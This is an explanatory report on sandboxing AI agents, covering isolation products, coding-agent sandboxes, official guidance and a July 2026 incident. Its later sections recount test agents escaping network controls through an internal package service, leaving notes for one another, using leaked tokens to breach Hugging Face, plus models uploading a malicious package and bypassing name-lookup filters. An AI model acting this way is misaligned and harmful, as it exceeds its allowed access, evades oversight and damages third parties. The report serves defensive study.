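The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc almost always released a fix on the day they announced the flaw. They learned of the flaws privately and held back the announcement until the fix was ready, so the same-day releases don't show how quickly they fixed the flaws. In gVisor, the fixes for the four most recent flaws appeared 165 to 458 days before the official announcements.

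Users get an engine's fixes only when the product adopts the new version. gVisor users who follow its regular releases get fixes immediately. microsandbox updates its engine every one to three months, and Daytona's standard installation gets a current version of runc through Docker. An earlier version of the study rated Daytona much worse because the researchers assumed that users installed runc from Ubuntu, which had declined to fix three of the flaws in its runc package.

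Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, during which Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 releases. Self-hosted E2B had used the same Firecracker build for 399 days.

These figures overstate how long users were exposed to a known danger, because an old engine is a problem only once it lacks an important fix. Arrakis had lacked one such fix for about 90 days and another for a week. E2B had lacked one for at least 44 days, and the researchers could not tell whether it had a second fix. Outsiders cannot see which version E2B's cloud service is running.

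Even so, an attacker needs only one of those days, and attackers can learn where to look from the announcement of a fix. The three microVM products offer stronger separation than Daytona in principle, but two of them were behind Daytona on updates.

Operators of self-hosted E2B or Arrakis can install a newer engine without waiting for the product's makers. Both products are therefore ready with configuration and connecting code, provided somebody tests each new engine version with the product. Customers of E2B's cloud service can't update the engine themselves and have to trust the company to do it.

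### Why the study names no winner

The researchers turned their measurements into four questions and rated each product as passing, passing with reservations or failing:

- How hard is it to escape to the host?
- How little can the code learn about the host?
- Can the operator add protective layers?
- Do fixes arrive promptly?

No product fully passed all four questions. Only gVisor fully passed the question about escape, and it also passed the one about updates. microsandbox passed the escape question with reservations and fully passed the other three.

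A total score would rank the products misleadingly. If a pass counted for two points and a pass with reservations for one, microsandbox would come first with seven points out of eight, ahead of gVisor with six. But hardly anybody has looked for flaws in microsandbox. It would lose only one point for this, although it may be the most important fact about the product for an operator worried about break-outs.

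The researchers also object that the questions cover different kinds of risk, which need different remedies. An operator can fix slow updates in an afternoon, but a shared kernel is part of how every container works. How much each answer should count depends on the operator and the workload.

gVisor is the only one of the five that is ready as shipped for protecting the host in this scenario, provided that the agent's programs run in it. This grade rests on a single server and on software from May 2026, and new releases can change the picture quickly. The researchers plan further work on the products' own configuration, including network controls and the handling of secrets, and are holding back an overall ranking until then.

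### Speed, memory and graphics processors

Developers won't use a stronger sandbox if it slows their agents down too much or can't run their programs. The five-product study did not measure speed, and comparable figures are scarce. AWS's start-up figure for Firecracker covers only the engine, on one type of server. Pillar Security's *your ai agent will run untrusted code now what* gives a start-up time of about 150 milliseconds for E2B's microVMs, without describing the measurement method.

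E2B's reported start-up time of 150 milliseconds matters more the more often the agent needs a new sandbox. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are too cumbersome for a single Python call that takes 50 milliseconds. Starting an E2B sandbox for such a call would bring the total to 200 milliseconds, three quarters of it spent waiting. A thousand calls, each in a new sandbox, would add two and a half minutes.

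The agent could run all its calls in the same microVM, which would then need to start only once. But later calls would have access to whatever earlier ones left behind, such as a file with injected text. Sandlock's developers aim for a start-up time of less than 10 milliseconds by using Linux kernel features to restrict an ordinary process. This saves time, but the process shares the host kernel, as a container does.

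A start-up delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters when an agent works on a program for 20 minutes. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that gives each agent job its own virtual machine, uses Firecracker on the grounds that it is the strongest isolation that still starts quickly enough.

Memory is harder to compare. AWS's figure for Firecracker leaves out the memory that the inner kernel and the agent's programs use, and the five-product study did not measure how much memory the sandboxes used. By default, each E2B or microsandbox microVM in the study had about 0.5 GiB of memory, and each Arrakis microVM had about 18 GiB. Only three Arrakis microVMs would fit on the 64 GiB test server if each used its full allocation.

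Some agents also need a graphics processor (GPU), for example to train a small model. Daytona's interface has a setting for how much GPU capacity a sandbox may use. The list of simulated devices that AWS published at Firecracker's launch contains no GPU. Having few devices gives an intruder less to attack, but it can rule out Firecracker for jobs that need a GPU.

These trade-offs may help explain why stronger isolation is not yet the norm. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on Mac sandboxes, reports that products relying on the operating system or a programming language for isolation dominate the market. Docker now provides stronger isolation by running each coding agent in its own microVM, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*.

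### Official guidance

AISI needs sandboxes because it tests what models can do with real tools. In August 2025, it released three as add-ons for Inspect, its open-source software for testing models. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, existing sandboxes were too limited. For example, some could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or to files.

One add-on uses Docker containers and is the easiest to start with. Another uses Kubernetes to run larger environments, and the third uses Proxmox to run full virtual machines for the most dangerous tests. With all three, Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands in, so generated code never runs alongside the software that controls the test. AISI warns that an agent may one day try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

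The accompanying guidance classifies sandboxes by which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host, and how much of the network it can reach. The five-product study took its scenario from this system. The system is meant to help a team match the sandbox to the risk of a particular test, and it does not rate commercial products. AISI leaves the decision to the team's technical lead and a senior person accountable for the risk.

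The approach suits testing because somebody plans each test and knows roughly how dangerous it is. A company that lets agents handle whatever its employees ask for cannot assess each request this way, so it has to choose a sandbox for the most dangerous request it expects.

AISI regards accidental damage by agents as the main concern at present, but deliberate attempts to break out of containers are a growing threat. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that models escaped badly configured containers but solved none of the hardest tasks in the first tests. The revised paper adds Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once.

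Marchand and colleagues also cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which generally considers ordinary containers too weak a security boundary on their own. It recommends at least a hypervisor, with containers inside it to restrict the program further. By that standard, GoEx's container would need a virtual machine around it, which a developer can add with existing software.

### Attempts at a common scale

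A buyer who compares products often has only the makers' descriptions, and the word "sandbox" can mean anything from a microVM to a polite request not to touch certain files. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, an open project from March 2026, tries to make such claims comparable. It divides a sandbox into seven layers:

1. separation from the host
2. limits on resources
3. access to files
4. access to the network
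5. handling of passwords and keys
6. control of the agent's actions
7. monitoring

Each product receives a strength score from 0 to 4 for each layer, on a scale explained in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. A product scores 0 if nothing enforces the restriction and 1 if a program in the sandbox can ignore it. At 2, the program cannot get around the restriction from inside, but an operator could change it. At 3, the kernel enforces the restriction permanently, and at 4, the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can adjust the restriction.

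The TechRadar article is an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, a company with an interest in this market. He praises the scale for giving buyers precise questions to ask, but notes that most of the scores come from documentation and few from tests. The project's announcement, *agent sandbox taxonomy*, describes the first version as awaiting review and asks outsiders to correct its scores.

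The five-product study shows how much a score based on documentation can miss. Containers use permanent kernel restrictions, which would suggest a 3 for separation from the host, but Daytona's privileged mode switches off several of them. Arrakis would get a 4, the top score, because it uses a microVM, even though its engine lacked two important fixes. Neither score accounts for the engine's age. The project supplies a test program that can check some claims in a running sandbox, which would help with Daytona.

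No product does well on all seven layers, so the project recommends combining several and taking the highest score for each layer. This works only if no product undoes another's protection. The study found six cases in which a product stopped an operator from adding a standard Linux restriction, five of them in Daytona.

TechRadar lists two more omissions in the scale. The scale does not cover the response to a sandbox failure, such as replacing stolen passwords or shutting the agent down. A product also scores higher for keeping good logs, regardless of how soon somebody reads them.

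The taxonomy's method for assessing threats has a more basic problem. Data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and password layers each score at least 2. A sandbox could meet this condition and still let an agent email the customer list to a stranger through a permitted mail provider, even with the network restriction working as intended and its strength scored correctly.

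## Coding agents on a developer's own computer

AISI's scenario involves a server dedicated to running untrusted code, but most developers run coding agents on the laptop that also holds their passwords, private files and unfinished work. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the most widely used agents. The model runs in the cloud, but its commands run on the laptop, and without a sandbox they have all the developer's permissions.

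Both companies built their local sandboxes from operating system features. This avoids the need for a virtual machine and lets the agent work directly in the developer's project, with the tools already installed.

### The operating-system features behind the sandboxes

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, a built-in framework that applies a set of rules to a process. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a process with its own restricted view of the files and the network. Codex adds seccomp, the kernel's filter for system calls. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks one kind of connection between programs on the same machine.

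The restrictions pass from a command to every process it starts, so a test script can't escape them by launching a second program. All of these features leave the command running on the host kernel, as containers do.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from reaching the network except through a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and checks each requested address against an allow-list. Tools such as npm, which downloads software packages, use the proxy automatically. Most database drivers don't, so they can't connect even when the address is on the list, and a script that deletes test accounts from a database would fail. Anthropic suggests exempting such a script from the sandbox and asking the user before each run. The script then has the developer's full access, and the agent can edit it if it is stored in the project folder.

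On Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox of its own, so a developer who wants one has to run it inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. Codex had none either when OpenAI's David Wiesen joined the team in September 2025. Users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why three existing Windows features did not solve the problem:

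- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need to access. A coding agent may start Git, Python or any build tool it chooses.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. It provides strong isolation but keeps the agent away from the developer's actual project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.
- Integrity labels stop a process with low trust from changing files with higher trust. Codex could run at low trust if the project carried the same label, but then every other low-trust process on the machine could write to the project as well.

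OpenAI's first prototype created an artificial identity called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to change the project folder. Windows then checked every write against both the developer's permissions and those of the new identity. This worked for files, but the prototype restricted network access only by setting variables that directed traffic to a dead address, so any program that ignored them could still connect.

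Windows Firewall could block such programs, but its rules apply to a whole user account or to a program wherever it runs. Blocking Python's internet access for the agent would have blocked it for the developer too. The final version therefore creates two more Windows accounts, uses the firewall to cut one off from the internet, and runs the agent's commands under one or the other. Setting this up requires administrator rights. The design also needs a separate program to start the commands, and extra read permissions because one Windows user normally can't read another's files.

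### What the agent may do without asking

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off | On |
| What commands can read | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| What commands can change | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Network access | None until somebody approves an address | None until the user enables it |
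| If the sandbox can't work | Runs commands without it | On macOS, refuses to run the command |

All the Claude Code entries except the first apply once a user has switched the sandbox on. The last row matters on recent versions of Ubuntu Linux, whose default security policy stops bubblewrap from working. A Claude Code user who doesn't notice the failure may believe the sandbox is active when it isn't. A setting makes Claude Code exit instead of running without the sandbox.

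By default, commands in both sandboxes can read password files and the keys for other servers. The lack of network access makes this less dangerous, but it is the only barrier between those secrets and an attacker. Claude Code has a setting that blocks reads outside the project. Codex has a similar option in beta, described in OpenAI's *Permissions*. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for its Codex users, warns that as of April 2026 the agent could read almost anything regardless of configuration. OpenAI may have fixed this since.

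According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. It also asks before calling an outside tool whose own description labels it destructive. If the folder isn't under version control, Codex recommends read-only mode. This is sensible because the agent gets write access most easily where Git can restore at least the committed files.

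Claude Code's sandbox has two modes. One keeps the usual permission prompts, and the other runs most sandboxed commands without them. In the second mode, certain deletions still go through the normal permission check.

When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user has to approve the retry, unless a rule already permits the command. In the mode that skips all permission checks, no prompt appears. This gives an agent that tends to work around obstacles an approved way to bypass the sandbox. Anthropic lets users and administrators turn the retry off, and anyone who relies on the sandbox for security should turn it off.

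### Files that other programs trust

A server sandbox can throw away everything the agent wrote, but a coding agent is useful only if its changes end up in the real project. Editors, build tools and colleagues' computers will then load those changes.

Suppose an agent changes a project's editor settings to indent new lines by two spaces instead of four. The agent may have permission to do this because the settings file is in the project folder. The editor runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full permissions. When the developer next opens the project, the editor loads the new setting as if the developer had chosen it.

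Project settings can determine which programs an editor starts, as well as harmless things like indentation. A program started this way would run outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox had worked as designed.

Both makers respond with lists of protected paths. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can't change the editor settings folders `.vscode` and `.idea`, or the files that define Claude Code's own permissions and extensions. Codex makes the folders `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only. Its default list contains no editor folders, but users can add them.

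The lists of protected files also affect recovery. Codex protects the whole `.git` folder, which contains the project's history. Claude Code protects only the parts of it that can start programs or change Git's behaviour, so that the agent can make commits. Under Claude Code, a faulty command could damage the history a developer would need to undo the agent's work. Neither sandbox restores files, so recovery depends on Git, backups or the file checkpoints that some coding agents keep.

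Protected paths can also interfere with normal work. If a Git merge needs to replace a protected file, the merge fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Claude may offer to run it outside the sandbox.

No list can protect the source code, because the agent's job is to change it. A test the agent writes may run first in the sandbox, then in the developer's terminal, and later on a company server that holds other passwords. OpenAI warns that other tools or users can later run such files outside the original sandbox, and tells users to treat changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive.

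Somebody therefore has to review the changes before running them elsewhere. Patil and colleagues preferred checking results to reading code, because code is hard to read. A coding agent's result is itself code, so checking results loses much of its advantage.

### Fewer prompts and better decisions

Coding agents relied mainly on approval prompts before they had sandboxes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. A sandbox replaces many small decisions with one decision about what the agent may access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes the same argument.

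Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but it doesn't describe the tasks or how it counted the prompts. The figure measures only convenience, so it doesn't show how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped or whether developers considered the remaining prompts more carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, also reports that users approve 97% of prompts, another self-reported figure. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

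In an Anthropic test reported by the blog Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a separate model that judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the classifier the default, and no independent team has repeated the test yet.

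Even if the numbers are right, they support the classifier, not specifically the sandbox. In auto mode, which Anthropic has made the default on several plans, the classifier decides on actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. The sandbox is off by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

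The classifier still missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and an attacker would look for others like them. The sandbox doesn't depend on anyone recognising a command as dangerous. A developer can use both, so that the sandbox limits the damage from the commands the classifier misses.

### NVIDIA's recommendations

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published a list of controls for coding agents. The guidance, *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, treats prompt injection as the main threat, for example through instructions hidden in a downloaded project.

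The team wants the operating system to enforce the restrictions. An agent's own software can check a command before it starts, but cannot control what the command launches. An attacker can therefore have a permitted program start a forbidden one.

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | What existing features provide |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to approved addresses | Mandatory | Both sandboxes, but Claude Code's web tools follow separate rules |
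| Block changes outside the project | Mandatory | Both sandboxes, but Claude Code's file tools follow separate rules |
| Block changes to agent configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Partly, through protected paths |
| Block reading outside the project | Recommended | Optional settings |
| Put the editor and all helper programs in the sandbox | Recommended | A container or virtual machine around the whole set-up |
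| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | A microVM or full virtual machine |
| Ask again each time the agent needs an exception | Recommended | Only partly |
| Keep passwords and keys away from the agent | Recommended | Optional masking in Claude Code |
| Clear out old code and secrets from the sandbox | Recommended | Disposable virtual machines |

The two products come closest to meeting the mandatory controls on network access and on files outside the workspace. The control on configuration files is harder to meet, because NVIDIA wants developers to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve an agent's changes. Claude Code enforces its protected paths without exception inside the sandbox, but not for commands that the user approves for a retry outside it. Turning off the retry closes this gap for sandboxed commands.

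NVIDIA also counts plain-text instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` as configuration, because an attacker who changes one can influence the agent in every later session. Anthropic's list of protected paths doesn't include `CLAUDE.md`. Blocking changes to it would stop the agent from updating its project notes, which developers may want it to do.

Developers can use Anthropic's sandbox runtime to follow the recommendation to sandbox helper programs. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside the runtime or a container, so that the file tools, extensions and hooks (commands that start automatically at certain events) are behind one boundary. A separately installed editor stays outside that boundary unless the developer moves it in too.

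Asking users to approve the same kind of action repeatedly conflicts with the effort to reduce prompts. When a Claude Code user permits a new address, the permission lasts for the rest of the session, which NVIDIA considers inadequate. In auto mode, permission can apply to a single command, but a classifier grants it instead of the user.

NVIDIA leaves the user to deal with errors in the model's output. The controls would reduce the damage from a mistaken command that deletes files outside the project, but not from the faulty query that deletes Testa's account.

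### A microVM that feels like the developer's Mac

For *SideKernel*, Dimitrios Prasakis of the Georgia Institute of Technology surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 currently used a sandbox, and 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 60% had never considered using one, and about a quarter thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained about network connections, eight about having to set everything up again, and seven about sharing files. Prasakis recruited the participants through his own contacts, a start-up community and his university, and a third worked in security. He treats the results as informal signals. Sandbox use may well be lower among developers in general than in this sample.

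Prasakis wanted an open-source sandbox that had its own kernel, ran locally on a Mac and was designed for agents used in a terminal. He found four, but one didn't work on either of the Macs he tried, and the other three lacked many of the conveniences his survey participants wanted. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents in microVMs, met his other requirements but isn't open-source.

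SideKernel starts a Linux microVM through Apple's own virtualisation framework. Most of its design aims to make the microVM feel like the developer's Mac:

- The current project folder appears inside automatically, and changes go both ways. Other files enter only after the user approves each transfer outside the microVM.
- Claude Code is already installed, with the user's extensions copied from the Mac.
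- A proxy on the Mac adds the Claude login to outgoing requests, so the microVM doesn't have to keep it.
- If the agent starts a test website, SideKernel makes it available in the Mac's browser without further setup.
- The microVM is temporary, but a `save` command keeps installed software for later sessions.

Prasakis compared five products on 23 yes-or-no tests. A product passed a test if it had a built-in way, however awkward, to do the task. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12.

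| | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| File sharing (9 tests) | 8 | 6 |
| Networking (5 tests) | 3 | 5 |
| Setting up the environment (9 tests) | 8 | 8 |

Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel have equal totals, but they differ in an important way for security. Docker Sandboxes has an egress allow-list that users can change while the agent is working, and it shows which addresses the sandbox has contacted. SideKernel can only leave the network open or block everything except Claude's own service, so an agent that needs one package from one website would need access to the whole internet. Docker Sandboxes also supports several coding agents and can store the user's other passwords, whereas SideKernel supports only Claude Code and its own login.

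SideKernel is more convenient for moving single files, copying text and images, and opening network ports. But Prasakis notes that a malicious agent could use the automatic port feature to offer a harmful service on the Mac.

SideKernel's developer chose the tests and ran them himself. Fixed pass criteria make favourable scoring harder, but the choice of tests still reflects the problems SideKernel was built to solve. The tests don't measure speed or whether new users find the product easier. They also include no attempt to break out of a microVM, so the security argument rests on the separate kernel.

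That kernel doesn't solve the problem of trusted files. Prasakis accepts that the agent can read, change or destroy anything in the shared project folder. The changed editor setting would reach the Mac with or without a microVM. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is less separated from the host, but it blocks that change when a sandboxed command attempts it. Docker Sandboxes also shares the project folder by default, so its users must also decide which changed files to trust.

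### Readiness on a developer's computer

The macOS and Linux features for keeping an agent's commands inside a project are ready with configuration and connecting code. OpenAI and Anthropic have already written most of that code. Codex users on macOS get the main restrictions by default, while Claude Code users have to enable the sandbox and should disable retries outside the sandbox. Windows is equally ready, but only because OpenAI put considerable work into combining parts that were each unsuitable alone. Developers who want a separate kernel can add Docker Sandboxes, which also offers more complete network control. SideKernel, another option, is still a prototype.

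Developers need new software to decide which of the agent's files are safe to run outside the sandbox. Protected paths cover some known settings, and moving the editor and build tools into the agent's virtual machine delays the problem until the code leaves that machine. Neither Claude Code's nor Codex's sandbox can distinguish a useful change to a build script from a harmful one, so a developer still has to read the change.

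## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: the network boundary and credentials

By default, the sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex rely on network restrictions to keep the developer's passwords on the laptop. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test got past network restrictions and reached the internet through a service OpenAI had given them for installing software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets.

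### Ways to limit network access

The simplest restriction is to give the agent no network access. No data can leave, but the agent can't install a missing package or query a remote database. The other methods let some traffic through.

A firewall can enforce an egress allow-list by dropping every connection to an address that isn't on it. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), most of these lists exist to stop data from leaving, so the people who write them judge each address by what could leak through it.

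A proxy, like the one Claude Code's sandbox uses, can log each request and apply finer rules than a firewall, such as allowing downloads but not uploads.

A package mirror is an internal server that fetches software from public registries and keeps copies. Agents install packages from the mirror instead of the registries. A mirror that fetches packages on demand needs its own internet connection.

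Filtered name lookup works one step earlier. Before a program connects to `example.com`, it looks up the site's numeric address on a name server, and a filtering name server returns addresses only for approved names. A program that already knows an unapproved site's numeric address can still connect unless a firewall also blocks the connection.

### What happened in July

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran each agent's commands in a container without direct internet access. The agents got software packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. In its first statement, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, OpenAI called this setup a "highly isolated environment".

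The trouble had begun two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The task was impossible because the agent had no internet access. It tried to reach the files by attacking the package service, which failed but left a file on the service. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another on the service, using the credential OpenAI had given them for downloading packages. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet.

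An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the package service unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses, removed the shared credential from new jobs and resumed its security tests on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

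Many of the agents were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes were among these 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They found Hugging Face users' access tokens on the public web and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

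Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, made the connection only on 20 July, after a new alert on its own systems.

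| Component | Its job | What the setup took for granted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | Keep each agent's commands separate | Agents stay inside | Two agents took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox |
| Outbound network controls | Block direct internet connections | No permitted service offers a way around them | They blocked a direct attempt, and the agent then went through the package service |
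| Package service | Supply software | Agents only ask for packages | It passed on other internet requests and stored the agents' notes |
| Shared package credential | Let agents download packages | Agents use it for nothing else | Agents used it to write notes to one another |
| Hugging Face's data pipeline | Process datasets that users upload | A dataset cannot take over the server that reads it | It ran the agents' code |

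### An allowed service brings its own reach

GitLab, which sells software development tools, concludes that an allow-list "hands your AI workload the reach of any destination it can take over." The package service had an internet connection, administrator accounts and undiscovered flaws, and an agent that controlled it could reach anything the service could. It had seemed unlikely to leak data because it belonged to OpenAI.

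The same reasoning applies to the agent that deletes test accounts. Its allow-list has to include the database server. If the agent took over that server, it could also contact whatever the server can contact, perhaps the machine that stores the backups.

Several security specialists said that a properly configured sandbox would have contained the agents. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), a Hungarian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes the researcher Martin Boone, who attributed the incident to human error and would expect an isolated test environment to have no physical connection to the internet. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls the incident a classic isolation failure, in which every agent could reach one shared component with network access.

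Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents did not need the package service because they could have asked a person or another agent to put packages in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction.

The critics are largely right about this incident. The agents could not have taken the route they did if they had been unable to contact the package service, or if the service had been unable to contact the open internet. A read-only folder would also have prevented them from leaving notes there.

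Their reply follows from the argument about reach, though, because a sandbox with no permitted services has no reach to inherit. But many agents need such services. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* recommends an internal package registry, local imitations of outside services and a firewall that drops all other traffic. It acknowledges that somebody has to keep the registry and the imitations up to date. An agent that has to change a live database or send a real email can't work in this environment.

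Even ExploitGym's own setup isn't completely closed. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor whose research centre developed the test, says it is meant to run with tightly restricted network access, according to a ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews. The reference version includes proxies that limit which outside services an agent can reach. Untrusted code can contact these proxies, so their security matters too.

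GitLab proposes a compromise for package services. The operator should:

- block functions that a program downloading packages never needs, such as administration;
- let the service contact only the registries it serves;
- watch for unusual traffic, such as large outgoing transfers;
- protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet.

A developer can implement all four measures with existing software. The second is the most important because it still helps after an agent has taken over the service.

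OpenAI's first repair dealt with the weaknesses the company knew about in early July, but patching wasn't enough because the agents could still contact a package service that had internet access. They needed only one more flaw, and they found it within about a day of the tests resuming.

Stronger separation from the host would not have closed that route either. The Stack reported that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. It also described a talk on 1 July in which OpenAI's Abhishek Bhardwaj, the developer of Arrakis, recommended microVMs over containers and gVisor. OpenAI later reported that two agents did get control of the surrounding virtual machine, which suggests the sandboxes were less sound than The Stack's account implied. OpenAI did not require microVMs for all jobs in this research environment until 20 July.

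### How far the incident applies to other agents

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the safety filters, instructions and automatic reviews that its customers' agents have. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, which already knew which behaviour to look for.

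The chain of events also took an unusual amount of computing time, which JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts at 3 million GPU hours. A typical company's agents don't have that much computing time and aren't asked to find security flaws. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, agrees in a commentary for SC Media that the test did not represent normal business use.

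The agent with the spreadsheet is harder to dismiss, since its task had nothing to do with security. It attacked the package service because that was one of the few tools it could reach. An ordinary coding agent that can't download a file is in a similar position, although its makers may have trained and instructed it to stop when blocked.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The July breach can't confirm or refute this, because OpenAI had not used the stricter setup its critics describe. The breach does show that an operator can't assume an internal service is safe just because nobody has found a flaw in it yet.

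### Faulty parts and faulty setups

A flaw in a component and a mistake in how it is used need different fixes. JFrog confirmed that its package service had previously unknown flaws when customers ran it themselves, and released a corrected version for all of them. But no JFrog update could change OpenAI's decision to let its test agents share a service that had internet access, so OpenAI had to change that itself.

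A developer can choose a good sandbox and still expose the program inside it, as happened on Modal, a cloud platform that the agents also used during the attack. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Modal's chief technology officer said a customer had left an entry point open to the internet. OpenAI's report adds that this entry point required no login and that the agent gained control of the customer's container but not of Modal's platform.

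Anthropic also ran misconfigured evaluations, dating back to April, in which its models breached three real organisations. It disclosed the breaches on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one case, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Public registries allow uploads as well as downloads, so adding one to an allow-list can give an agent a way to affect strangers' computers. A download-only mirror would remove that route.

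OpenAI's network restrictions failed again on 20 September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past the filter on name lookups and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Fixing the filter would prevent that bypass, but a separate firewall that blocks unapproved connections would also protect against other ways around the filter, because it doesn't depend on how the program found the address.

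### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

A sandbox limits what a program can do on one machine, but a password works from any machine that can contact the service. If an agent reads a database password inside a microVM and passes it on, the recipient can log in to the database without access to the microVM.

One of the agents in the July breach posted 14 Hugging Face tokens where agents in other test runs could read them, so the separation between runs no longer protected anything those tokens gave access to. At Hugging Face, the agents collected credentials from the first servers they controlled and used them to enter several internal systems.

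A proxy can keep a secret out of the sandbox by adding it to requests on the way out. For a web service that requires an API key, this works as follows:

1. The program in the sandbox sends its request with a dummy key.
2. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks that the request is going to the right service.
3. The proxy replaces the dummy with the real key and forwards the request.
4. The service's answer returns through the proxy to the program.

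SideKernel does this for the Claude login, whereas GoEx makes the real Slack token available inside its container.

The proxy has to read and change the request, so the program must accept the proxy as the other end of its encrypted connection. Database connections use different formats from web requests, so they need a proxy that can parse those formats.

A proxy that adds keys to requests can't prevent misuse, and neither can GoEx's symbolic credentials, because a harmful request gets a valid key too. A proxy that holds many keys is also an attractive target. Like OpenAI's package service, it accepts requests from untrusted code and has its own network access, so the operator should give it as few functions and permitted destinations as possible.

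### What a narrow token can express

A token's scopes can limit the damage if it is stolen or misused, and so can an expiry date, if the service sets one. Karliner recommends giving each agent credentials that cover only its task and, where possible, expire soon.

His example is an agent that reconciles invoices. It may read financial records and propose corrections, but changing a supplier's bank details or making a payment should require separate authorisation. A token can enforce this if the accounting service has separate permissions for these actions. If the service has only a single "edit records" permission, the developer has to put another check in front of the service.

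An ordinary access token can't make permission depend on the reason for an action. For example, it can't allow a change of bank details only if the supplier has moved to a new bank, or the deletion of an account only if it is a test account.

An expiry date helps most with forgotten secrets. The agents found the Hugging Face tokens on the public web. If each token had expired an hour after its owner created it, the tokens would probably have been useless. Expiry helps less against an agent that already has a valid token and works fast. The first code ran on Hugging Face's servers only a day after the 14 tokens were discovered.

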